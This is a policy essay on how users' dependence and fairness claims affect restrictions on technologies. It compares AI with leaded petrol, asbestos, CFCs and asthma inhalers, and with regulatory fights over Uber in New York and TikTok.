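Sponsorship makes a claim less informative, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI saves small firms a lot of time. An independent researcher would report large savings 80% of the time if they were real and 20% of the time if they were not, so such a report should raise the official's confidence to 80%. A sponsored group might report large savings 95% of the time if they were real and 90% of the time if they were not. Its report should still raise the official's confidence, but only to about 51%.

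People don't have to trust a claim's sponsor when they can check the claim themselves. For example, many small firms do lack a legal department, regardless of who pays a council to point it out.

### People harmed when AI stays unrestricted

People harmed by AI have fairness claims too, sometimes about the same product that others want to keep. In August 2025, the same month that users were campaigning to keep GPT-4o, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the model had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and drawn him into relying on it. OpenAI denied responsibility.

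Some of those harmed may never have used the AI. Three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI over the use of AI tools to make sexually explicit images of them (Michigan Public, 2026). Stability AI publishes its models' weights, which makes it easier for users to remove safety restrictions. The teenagers have a strong hardship claim because any benefit went to other people, and they could not have protected themselves by avoiding the product.

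Displaced workers can argue both that they planned around conditions that later changed and that they are shut out of opportunities others already have. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. Some of the young workers had chosen their degrees before ChatGPT existed and were struggling to enter jobs that older colleagues already held. Other changes in the economy may explain part of the decline, so the study does not prove that AI displaced them.

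Each of these claims supports only a restriction that would prevent the harm in question. A rule on chatbots for teenagers would not help a young programmer find work, and neither would withdrawing the record-writing tool that omits patients' allergies.

People who lose from a restriction do not always win against those it protects. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced lawsuits from parents and pressure from regulators. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Some teenagers who were deeply attached to the characters protested, but the company went ahead. This counts against the premise that fairness claims give users' objections force, although teenagers cannot vote and the company faced serious legal risks if it kept offering them these chats.

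### Plans made around what the law allowed

The planning claim is most closely connected to dependence. The argument is that people made commitments because the law allowed something, cannot undo them without large losses, and could reasonably expect the law to stay the same, so the government should reduce or share their losses when it changes the law.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act protected firms that had invested under the old law. Its requirements for high-risk systems mostly did not apply to systems already on the market when those requirements took effect, unless their design later changed significantly. But an old system can be as dangerous as a new one. For example, a hiring system that wrongly rejects applicants harms them just as much if the employer bought it before the rules took effect.

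The more general objection is that a government that permits an activity hasn't promised to keep permitting it. Everyone knows that laws change, just as competitors' prices do, and nobody compensates a bookkeeper when a rival starts charging less. People who call a restriction unfair because they had planned around the old rules therefore need to show more than that the activity was legal.

American courts require federal agencies to consider some claims from people who have planned around an existing policy. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created DACA, a programme that let certain people without legal status who had come to the United States as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In 2017 the department decided to end it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the way the department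 had done this was unlawful, partly because it had not considered how people had relied on the programme. The challengers said DACA recipients had enrolled in degree courses, started businesses and bought homes.

The department pointed out that DACA expressly gave nobody substantive rights. The Court replied that this might weaken the claims of reliance but did not excuse the department from considering them. An agency in this position must ask whether people relied on its policy, decide how significant their reliance was, and weigh it against competing concerns, which it may still find more important. The duty is therefore procedural, but neglecting it can cause long delays. The department lost in court almost three years after announcing that it would end DACA.

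If a federal regulator had approved the record-writing tool and now wanted to withdraw its approval, it would have to consider the clinics that had reorganised their work because of that approval, and perhaps whether a gradual withdrawal would be enough. But it could still conclude that leaving allergies out of records was too dangerous.

The duty would not apply to Congress, or to a provider that withdrew the tool itself. It also protects reliance on government policy, so clinics would have a weaker case if the regulator had never taken a position on the tool. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had changed its requirements after they applied for approval. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them on that point, finding the agency's decisions sufficiently consistent with its earlier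 guidance.

**Right-to-compute laws.** Some American legislators want stronger protection than a duty to consider reliance. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. Under it, government restrictions on people's ability to own or privately use computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Most business regulation faces a much easier test. The law's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. The law also requires a risk management policy from those who use AI to control critical infrastructure.

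Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have introduced their own versions of Montana's law, and the New Hampshire proposal would have put the right into the state constitution. Montana's law is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it, and it cannot block a valid federal restriction. It also does not require companies to keep supplying anyone, so a Montana bookkeeper whose AI runs on a provider's computers would have no claim under it if the provider retired the model.

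The right applies equally to someone who bought a computer yesterday and to a clinic that has relied on AI for years. A state that adopts such a law therefore makes some restrictions harder to impose even before people depend on AI.

Political theorists have tried to explain which plans deserve protection by asking which expectations were legitimate. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations for Public Administration* (2017), Alexander Brown ties legitimacy to public authorities' responsibility for creating the expectations. On that approach, clinics would have a stronger claim if the regulator had encouraged them to buy the tool than if it had merely failed to stop them.

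In *Legal Transitions without Legitimate Expectations* (2020), Fergus Green, a political theorist who also works on the move away from fossil fuels, rejects legitimate expectations as the basis for deciding whom to help. One difficulty is that the idea can become circular. Whether a firm could legitimately expect protection from a change in the law depends partly on whether the government ought to provide it, which is what the expectation was supposed to settle.

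Suppose a regulator warns in January 2027 that it will withdraw an AI payroll system within a year unless the provider fixes a specific fault. One accountancy firm has used the system since 2025. Another, of the same size and wealth, buys it in March 2027, after the warning. The provider does not fix the fault, the regulator withdraws the system, and each firm loses $40,000.

The firms have equal hardship claims, but the first has a stronger planning claim because it committed before the warning. That claim may not cover its whole loss, however. If $10,000 of the $40,000 came from extra features it bought in April 2027, after the warning, only the other $30,000 came from plans it made without knowing the risk.

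The government has a reason to treat the firms differently even if, like Green, it rejects legitimate expectations as the test. Suppose the second firm thought there was a 50% chance of withdrawal. It expected to gain $30,000 if the system stayed available and to lose $40,000 if it was withdrawn, so it would lose an average of $5,000 by buying. If it expected the government to cover the whole loss, it would gain an average of $15,000. A promise of full compensation would therefore encourage firms to become dependent on a system that the regulator had just called faulty.

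Warning people that an AI system may be restricted weakens their later claim that they had planned around it, but only if the warning is specific. Public figures have warned about AI in general for years, and a bookkeeper could not have learned from them that her payroll software would disappear. If general warnings were enough, a regulator could defeat every future claim of this kind by announcing that any AI system might one day be restricted.

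The second firm may also have had less choice than the dates suggest. If its competitors had already used the system to cut their prices, it could have lost its clients by waiting for the regulator's decision.

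## Why lead, asbestos and CFCs were hard to give up

By the time governments restricted leaded petrol, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), people had relied on all three for decades. Most Americans who bought a car in 1965 had heard no warning about the lead in their petrol, and some of their engines needed it. By contrast, a firm that buys a payroll system after a regulator's warning has little basis for complaining that it wasn't told.

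Those restrictions did eventually take effect, so these cases can help explain what delays a restriction, but not how often dependence prevents one.

| | Leaded petrol in the US | Asbestos in the US | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warnings | 1920s | Lung disease by 1930, cancer by the 1960s | 1974 |
| Who came to depend on it | Owners of older cars, small refiners, pilots | Chlorine makers and the water utilities they supply | Refrigerator makers and owners, asthma patients |
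| Main fairness claim | Small refiners could not convert as quickly as large ones | A fast ban would endanger water treatment | Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem, and patients should not have to pay |
| How long the rules took | 1974 to 1996 for cars, unfinished for aircraft | 1979 to 2024, with deadlines up to 2037 | 1987 to 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in poorer ones |
| What made them possible | New cars that needed unleaded petrol, health evidence, tradable credits | A new law, working substitutes, long deadlines | Substitutes, extra time, money for poorer countries |

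### How the United States came to allow leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped it from igniting too early in an engine, a fault called knock. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and its maker suspended sales in May 1925.

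The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief doctor, held a conference on the fuel that month. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had warned that lead poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The companies blamed the deaths on poor manufacturing practice and argued that the country needed the fuel.

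A committee of experts examined 252 men in Ohio, many of them drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, but it cautioned that wider use might create new hazards and urged the government to keep studying them. The government left most of the later research to scientists paid by the industry.

Newell and Rogers say in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (2003) that refiners chose lead because it was cheap and because people were ignorant of its dangers. Lead was cheaper than alcohol, which also prevents engine knock. But by 1925 officials had heard the main objection to lead, even if nobody had yet proved it.

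Dependence cannot explain the decision to allow leaded petrol, because by then it had been on sale for only two years, sales had stopped, and drivers could still have managed without it. Early attempts to restrict a product can still fail if the harm is disputed and the product's makers control much of the evidence.

### How lead left petrol

The first big step away from leaded petrol was taken to protect catalytic converters, and had little to do with lead poisoning. Carmakers used the converters to cut other pollutants, as the Clean Air Act of 1970 required, but lead ruins them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required cars with converters, starting with the 1975 models, to run on unleaded petrol. It also made petrol stations sell unleaded and required the new cars to have fuel inlets that leaded nozzles would not fit.

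People who already had cars could keep buying leaded petrol, so the rule took nothing away from them. As they scrapped those cars, fewer drivers needed leaded petrol.

The EPA also limited the average amount of lead in each refinery's petrol. It had planned to start in 1975 but postponed the limits until October 1979. Large refineries could use 0.8 grams per gallon in the first year and 0.5 after that. Small refineries, about 60% of the total, had limits of between 0.8 and 2.65 grams, and the smallest had the loosest limits. Small refineries had a good case for leniency, since they often lacked the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. But lead from a small refinery is just as harmful, and the loosest limit allowed more than five times as much per gallon as the 0.5-gram limit for large refineries.

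Government policy had helped create this group of objectors. During the oil shortages of the 1970s, federal price and allocation controls favoured small refineries, and the number of refineries rose from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. After President Reagan removed the controls, the number fell back within two years. The small refiners who asked for relief from the lead limits were losing the protection of these controls at the same time.

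The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. Makers of lead additives said regulation was unnecessary because lead was disappearing from petrol anyway, and small refiners said they could not comply in time. Environmental groups and public health officials opposed relaxing the limits, and new evidence strengthened the link between leaded petrol and harm to children.

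Several large refiners also changed sides. They had already paid for equipment to replace lead, so weaker rules would have given their smaller competitors an advantage. *Leading the Charge*, a business history paper, adds that refiners were responding to public opinion, which was firmly against deregulation.

In 1982 the EPA tightened its rules by limiting leaded petrol to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon and phasing out most of the special treatment for small refineries. But it let refineries that used less lead than the limit allowed sell credits to those that used more. For example, a large refinery that sold 10 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter, with 0.9 grams of lead in each, would have used 2 million grams less than the limit allowed. A small refinery that sold 2 million gallons with 2.1 grams in each would have used 2 million grams too many, but it could comply by buying the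 large refinery's credits. Credits typically cost less than a cent per gram at first, so the small refinery would have paid under $20,000, or less than a cent for each gallon it sold.

The small refiners still went to court and won a little time. In January 1983 a federal appeals court struck down an interim limit of 1.90 grams that applied to them. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the EPA had given them too little notice and had little evidence that a market in credits would develop fast enough. In April the court upheld the limit of 1.1 grams as feasible for small refiners (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

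Newell and Rogers cite figures showing that traded credits rose from about 7% of all lead used in mid-1983 to more than 50% by mid-1987. From 1985 refineries could also save credits for later, which helped them when the limit fell to 0.5 grams that year and 0.1 in 1986. But hundreds of businesses, mostly large service stations, earned credits by adding alcohol to leaded petrol, and their error-filled reports slowed the EPA's inspections.

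The limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, and the replacement of old cars accounted for most of the rest. Dependence had its clearest effect at the end of the phase-out. The EPA estimated that removing the last 0.1 grams in 1988 would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million. It still waited, because it believed some older engines needed a trace of lead to protect their valve seats. The ban took effect in 1996, when almost no lead remained in petrol.

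### Aircraft that still burn leaded fuel

Most small aircraft with piston engines still use leaded fuel. The usual grade, called 100LL for "low lead", can contain about 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, nearly twice the limit the EPA set for leaded car petrol in 1982. Unsuitable fuel is more dangerous in a plane than in a car because losing power in flight can cause a crash, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve any replacement.

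In 2021 Santa Clara County, California, decided to stop selling leaded fuel at its airports after a study found higher blood lead levels in children living near one of them. Pilots objected, and in 2024 Congress stopped other airports from doing the same. According to the *FAA Reauthorization 2024 GA Title Summary* from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, an airport that sold the leaded fuel 100LL at any time in 2022 must allow its sale until the end of 2030 or until an approved unleaded alternative is available. The provision does not cover Santa Clara County.

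In Alaska the protection can last until the end of 2032. According to AOPA's *Congress passes FAA reauthorization*, Senator Dan Sullivan and the rest of the state's congressional delegation fought for this. They had a strong claim of hardship, because many Alaskan communities have no road to the rest of the state.

The FAA has since made the requirement a condition of federal airport grants. AVweb's *FAA Mandates 100LL Availability For Airport Improvement Program* reports that a replacement must suit nearly all piston-engine aircraft and meet an industry consensus standard or another suitable standard. Companies have developed unleaded fuels, but the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) warns that mixing Swift's fuel with GAMI's may not be safe. An airport that wants to sell unleaded fuel must also be able to supply 100LL.

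Leaded aviation fuel fits the argument from dependence better than the other cases, because its users persuaded Congress to override local restrictions. The lack of an accepted substitute explains this much better than disputed science does, since the EPA formally concluded in 2023 that lead from aircraft endangers public health. The protection Congress gave the fuel ends early if an accepted substitute becomes available.

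### Asbestos: a ban that failed in court

By 1930 a British government study had shown that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs, and by the mid-1960s researchers had firmly linked asbestos to cancer. Some manufacturers concealed evidence of the danger. Builders and carmakers kept using asbestos because it was cheap and resisted fire.

The EPA started work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and issued it ten years later. The rule would have ended the sale of almost all asbestos products in three stages. The EPA estimated that it would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted.

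In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos rule, finding that the agency lacked substantial evidence for it (Judge Smith, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991). For example, the EPA had estimated some of the benefits by assuming that workers' exposure was similar to that in comparable jobs, but had told the public about this only after the hearings closed. The court also faulted the agency for not properly considering less burdensome rules or the dangers of substitutes, such as replacement brakes that might not stop a car as well. It objected strongly to banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings at a cost of $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives.

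The challengers included asbestos companies and their trade associations, and the court relied on the wording of the law and gaps in the evidence. It left some of the ban in place. According to EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), new uses of asbestos remained illegal, as did a few products such as flooring felt. American manufacturers had already stopped making those products, so the surviving parts of the ban required almost no one to give anything up.

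The ruling discouraged the EPA for a generation. Rothschild (2024) recounts that the agency did not try to ban another chemical under the same law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, which many came to regard as ineffective.

Yet Americans largely gave up asbestos without a ban. Sick workers' lawsuits made it expensive to sell, and manufacturers found alternatives. By 2024 the country was using less than 0.1% as much raw asbestos as in the early 1970s. Most users could therefore manage without it, so their dependence is a poor explanation for why the 1989 rule failed.

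### Chlorine plants and drinking water

Raw asbestos was harder to phase out at the companies that still used it. They pass electricity through salt water to make chlorine, caustic soda and hydrogen. In some plants, an asbestos diaphragm separates the products, because chlorine and hydrogen can ignite if they mix. In 2024 three companies had eight plants with asbestos diaphragms, which held about a third of the country's capacity to make these chemicals.

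Congress had strengthened the law in 2016, so that the EPA could no longer consider cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable. In 2022 the agency proposed to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies still imported, and to give chlorine makers two years to stop using it.

The companies objected. So did some state and local officials, because utilities use chlorine to disinfect drinking water and treat sewage. Insurance Journal's *EPA Bans Asbestos, Still in Use Decades After Partial Ban* (2024) reports that an association of 350 public wastewater agencies warned that an immediate ban would "almost certainly cause shortages and price increases". Many of the people who could have lost out had never heard of an asbestos diaphragm, but public agencies lobbied the government on their behalf.

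The final rule stopped imports for chlorine production almost at once, which had little effect on the companies because they had already stopped importing and had enough asbestos in stock. It gave them until May 2029 to stop using asbestos, but a company converting several plants to membrane technology may take until 2032 for the second and 2036 for the third. The rule gave the Savannah River nuclear site until 2037 to replace its asbestos gaskets, partly because substitutes wear out sooner, so workers would be exposed to more radiation while changing them.

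Substitutes for the asbestos diaphragms had existed for decades. Engineers developed membranes in the early 1970s and began work on asbestos-free diaphragms in the mid-1980s. But the eight plants were between 42 and 83 years old, and converting them would cost around $3 billion. The EPA expected companies to make most of this investment eventually, even without the rule. It therefore estimated the rule's net effect on the industry as between a cost of $43 million a year and a saving of $1 million, depending on the discount rate and the price of caustic soda.

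The agency valued preventing cancers under the rule at only about $6,000 a year. That figure leaves out other diseases, some uses of asbestos, and the cleaner air from using less electricity. Even so, such a low estimate makes a long transition easier to defend.

How much time each company received also depended on what it told the EPA. OxyChem provided a detailed schedule for converting three plants one after another, and the longest deadline matches that schedule. Olin wanted seven years for its plants, but the EPA decided that Olin's letter and one-page slide were too little evidence and allowed five.

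Olin's *Petition Under Section 6(g) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) again asks for the other two years, in more detail. Olin says a 2029 deadline would force it to close a unit in Texas that makes 920 million pounds of chlorine a year. It says it would also have to install diaphragms containing PFAS, long-lasting chemicals with their own health risks, and that these diaphragms would stay in place for 15 to 20 years. This may all be true, but Olin gains from a delay and knows far more than the regulator about how quickly it could convert.

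In 2025 the EPA moved to reconsider the rule, but it dropped the plan within weeks. Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers* notes that Dekleva, the official explaining the agency's plans, had previously worked for the American Chemistry Council, one of the groups challenging the rule. In May 2026 Olin withdrew from the lawsuit to concentrate on its request for more time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026). The remaining industry groups dropped one of their three claims because companies were already complying with the requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

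On 19 November 2026 the court that had rejected the 1989 ban dismissed every challenge to the new one, including those from a union and health groups that wanted a stricter rule. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, wrote that none of the challengers had standing, meaning that none had properly shown an injury from the rule that the court could remedy. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the new ban the first asbestos ban under this law to survive an appeal.

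The court did not decide whether the ban was justified. Two months earlier, another panel of its judges had struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). The asbestos rule might also have been struck down if the industry groups had done more to establish their standing.

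### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Thomas Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs in 1928. CFCs were at first a safety improvement, because they replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, because manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or pumps. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change. Chemical companies, including DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science and opposed wider limits. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened it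 to end almost all production by 1996.

DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs in 1986. It was developing substitutes, which would struggle to compete while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The Montreal Protocol controlled the production and trade of CFCs, so people who already owned refrigerators could keep using them. In that respect it was more like a limit on training new AI models than a withdrawal of existing ones.

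Poorer countries argued that restricting CFCs would deny them benefits that rich countries already had. Rich countries had released most of the CFCs, while many families in China and India were still hoping to buy their first refrigerator. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries about ten more years to phase out CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching. For example, if equipping a factory to make refrigerators cost $1 million with CFCs and $1.3 million with a safer substitute, the fund would cover the $300,000 difference.

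China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since spent billions of dollars. The money probably helped persuade them, but the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

### What asthma patients paid

Asthma patients had a strong claim to hardship because many of their inhalers used CFCs to deliver the medicine. *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* explains that the treaty exempted essential medical uses to protect the supply until acceptable alternatives were available. The first American inhaler with a different propellant, hydrofluoroalkane (HFA), appeared in 1996. In 2005, the Food and Drug Administration announced that CFC inhalers containing albuterol, a common asthma drug, would have to be off the market by the end of 2008.

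Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that early in the switch from CFC to HFA inhalers, some manufacturers had already stopped making CFC inhalers while HFA inhalers were still in short supply and cost up to three times as much. Patients then paid part of the higher price. Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* describes a study by Anupam Jena and colleagues of more than 140,000 privately insured asthma patients. The average amount they paid for an albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010.

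Patients used inhalers slightly less as prices rose. A $10 increase reduced use by about 0.9 percentage points among adults and 0.5 among children. The researchers found no effect on hospital admissions or emergency visits, but they had no data on people without insurance, who faced larger price increases.

The new inhalers contained the same medicine, so the problem was price more than the lack of a working substitute. *Trends in Inhaler Prescriptions and Associated Cost in the United States* notes that the ban removed nearly all generic inhalers from the market, leaving patients with branded ones. According to OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015), the editors of JAMA Internal Medicine accused drug companies of using the ban to raise prices.

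Insurers could have shielded their customers from higher charges. *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* compares two health plans that raised patients' charges after the ban with two that kept them at the generic rate. How much patients lost therefore depended on their insurers as well as the ban.

Removing CFCs from inhalers brought only a small environmental gain. Harvard Medical School cites an estimate that inhalers produced less than a thousandth of CFC emissions. The new propellant is also a powerful greenhouse gas. The patients' complaint was therefore reasonable, although a permanent exemption would have required someone to keep producing CFCs just for inhalers.

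### Which delays were due to dependence

Comparing different uses of the same substance helps to separate dependence from disputed science, because a substance is equally toxic whoever uses it.

| Substance | Use that American rules ended or blocked early | Use that lasted longer |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Fuel for new cars with catalytic converters, 1975 | Aviation fuel, still on sale |
| Asbestos | New uses, 1989 | Chlorine production, until 2029 to 2036 |
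| CFCs | Most spray cans, 1978 | Albuterol inhalers, until the end of 2008 |

The gaps are at least 30 years long, and doubts about the science can explain little of them. Lobbying may explain some of the difference, since pilots and drug companies are better organised than people who buy hairspray. But the uses that lasted were also the ones people would have struggled to do without.

Dependence and missing substitutes are hard to tell apart, because a good substitute reduces both. The chlorine plants are the best evidence of dependence itself, because they had alternatives for decades, but the old equipment was still in place and water utilities needed the chlorine every day. For inhalers, the 18 years before 1996 were largely spent waiting for a substitute, and the slow switch to it took another 12.

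The longest delays came before there were any strict rules. Nearly 50 years passed between the warnings about leaded petrol and the first federal limits, and almost 60 between the British asbestos study and the EPA's ban. Disputed science and industry influence explain these delays better than dependence does, especially in the early years of leaded petrol. But the delays also allowed dependence to grow, as more cars that ran on leaded fuel came onto the road each year. Those cars later gave the EPA a reason to move slowly.

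Companies did not always lobby against restrictions. Large refiners, DuPont and the makers of new inhalers all stood to gain from them once they had alternatives to sell. An AI company with a safer model might likewise support a rule against its competitors' models, regardless of how it affected the people using them.

### What is different about AI

People have taken up AI much faster than they took up leaded petrol. Lead was in about nine-tenths of American petrol by the mid-1930s, over a decade after leaded petrol first went on sale. Within three and a half years of ChatGPT's launch, 45% of employed American adults were using generative AI. Regulators therefore have less time to act before people depend on AI. But much of this use is still light, and an AI subscription is easier to replace than an 80-year-old chlorine plant. The Pentagon, for example, removed Claude from its systems in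 a little over seven months.

AI models are also replaced quickly. Drivers took decades to scrap the cars that needed leaded fuel, whereas GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for only 451 days. A safety rule that applied only to new models could reach most users within a year or two, without taking away anything they already had. This would work only if providers kept retiring their old models and the new ones were safer.

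Providers can also improve software that is already in use. No refinery could remove the lead from petrol already in a car's tank, but the provider of the record-writing tool could add a check for missing allergies and send it to every clinic overnight. The clinics could then keep using the repaired tool instead of losing it to a ban. However, engineers often don't know what causes a fault in an AI model, whereas they knew exactly which ingredient to take out of petrol. An update can also introduce a new fault at every clinic at once.

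Updates do not help with models that people have downloaded and run themselves. These are more like the asbestos already in older buildings, which the 2024 rule still does not regulate, as Gelman points out.

Switching to a rival AI may not remove a fault, because AI companies train their models on similar data with similar methods. Replacements for lead, asbestos and CFCs also had problems, such as the PFAS in diaphragms that replaced asbestos ones, but these were usually different from the original problem. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

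If two record-writing tools both tend to miss allergies mentioned at the end of an appointment, a clinic cannot fix the problem by switching between them. A second supplier protects the clinic if the first goes bankrupt, but if both tools share a fault, the clinic needs a fallback that does not use AI, such as a receptionist who asks every patient about allergies and writes down the answer.

Regulators would also struggle to copy the lead credits for AI. A gram of lead from one refinery did about as much harm as a gram from another, so the EPA could let refineries trade credits and count the total. Nobody has a comparable unit for an AI's errors. A note that omits a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, while one that omits a preference for morning appointments would do little harm.

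## When users defend a technology and when they accept limits on it

Pilots had to lobby Congress to keep their leaded fuel. Some technology companies may get similar protection with much less effort, because officials already know that millions of voters use their products every day. Culpepper and Thelen (2019) call this advantage platform power in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*

### How platform power works and when it fails

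Platforms in this sense are companies that many people go through to get goods, services or information, such as Amazon, Uber and Google. A politician considering a rule that might disrupt one of them imagines how its users would react, and may drop the idea even if the company hasn't donated to her campaign or threatened to close an office. Platform power also differs from institutional business power, which comes from the state's own reliance on a firm.

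According to Culpepper and Thelen, a company has this power only if people both depend on it and like it. Consumers once depended on U.S. Steel but felt no affection for it, and they love Lego but can do without it. Amazon has this power because consumers depend on it and also like it.

Users can help defend a technology without organising, so it matters less that large groups tend to stay quiet, as Olson argued. A platform can also mobilise them. When American cities proposed rules that Uber disliked, the company often added a tab to its app that let riders object at the push of a button.

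Platform power weakens when users discover that their interests differ from the company's. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were gathering data through companies such as Google and Facebook. The public outrage helped strengthen a European privacy law then in draft.

Users' support also weakens when they judge a company as citizens rather than as customers. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions argued that Uber's prices were low because its drivers evaded the taxes that pay for the welfare state. The largest union's comic videos about this had more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left in 2017. Thelen told Good Authority, a political science website, that such campaigns are harder to run in the United States, where unions are weak.

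To protect a technology from regulation, users also have to vote where the rules are made. Airbnb has faced stricter rules than Uber in many cities, partly because its customers are visitors who vote elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts and competition authorities to be the biggest threat to platforms, because these bodies worry less than legislators do about angry users.

The theory is hard to test. A politician who never proposes a rule may have feared the platform's users or may simply not have wanted the rule. Anyone can also say afterwards that people were thinking as customers whenever the platform won and as citizens whenever it lost. The distinction has some experimental support, since prompting people in Japan to think of themselves as consumers raised their support for free trade by up to 9%. But that was a survey experiment about trade, so it is weak evidence of how people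 would react to losing a service.

### Uber in New York

New York is a better test because the city tried twice under the same mayor to limit Uber's growth. In 2015, Bill de Blasio wanted to hold Uber and similar companies to very slow growth while the city studied traffic congestion. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed riders long waits or no cars and invited them to email the city. It also ran television ads, and the state's governor took its side. The city dropped the cap in July and settled for a study and more data from Uber.

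Over the next three years New Yorkers used these services much more. The number of for-hire vehicles rose from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, and by July 2017 Uber provided more daily trips than the city's yellow taxis. Yet the second attempt to restrict the services succeeded, which would be surprising if heavier use made restrictions harder to pass. Uber again asked its riders to object, and some civil rights leaders warned that a cap would hurt Black passengers whom taxi drivers often refused to pick up. But in August 2018 the city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new for-hire licences for a year. It also voted to set minimum pay for drivers.

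The debate had changed by then. Several taxi and for-hire drivers had killed themselves within a few months, some after describing ruinous debts or falling incomes. Drivers had organised, and a series of scandals had damaged Uber's reputation. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's theory well, because New Yorkers who enjoyed cheap rides now had a reason to think about the people driving them.

But riders also had less to lose in 2018. A freeze at 63,000 vehicles would have stopped the service from spreading to neighbourhoods that still had few cars, while a freeze at 100,000 let every licensed car stay on the road and left riders with a fleet over 50% larger. The New York case therefore counts against the idea that growing use always protects a company from regulation. Nobody proposed banning Uber, however, so the case doesn't show that New Yorkers would have accepted losing it.

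### TikTok's long reprieve

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that threatened to take TikTok away from its American users, who numbered 170 million according to the company. Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data or influence opinion. The law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. If ByteDance did not sell by then, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app.

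Mobilising users did not prevent the law. In March 2024 TikTok showed many users a message urging them to call Congress, and they flooded congressional offices with calls. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. Some members said the calls had only confirmed their worries about the company's influence.

Public support for a ban was already falling. The Pew Research Center asked American adults several times whether they would support the government banning TikTok:

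| Share supporting a ban | March 2023 | Summer 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 32% | 34% |
| TikTok users | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| Non-users | 60% | 42% | 45% |

TikTok users were much less likely than non-users to support a ban, as the argument from dependence predicts. But support also fell by 15 percentage points among non-users, who had no account to lose, so growth in TikTok use cannot explain most of the change. Donald Trump's change of mind is a likelier explanation for some of it, at least among Republicans. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but joined it during the 2024 campaign and promised to save it.

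The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline for about half a day. After returning to office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the delay several times. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance completed a deal that gave a group of mostly American investors control of a new company to run the app in the United States, while ByteDance kept just under 20%. Critics questioned whether ByteDance's continuing role, including its ownership of the recommendation algorithm, satisfied the law.

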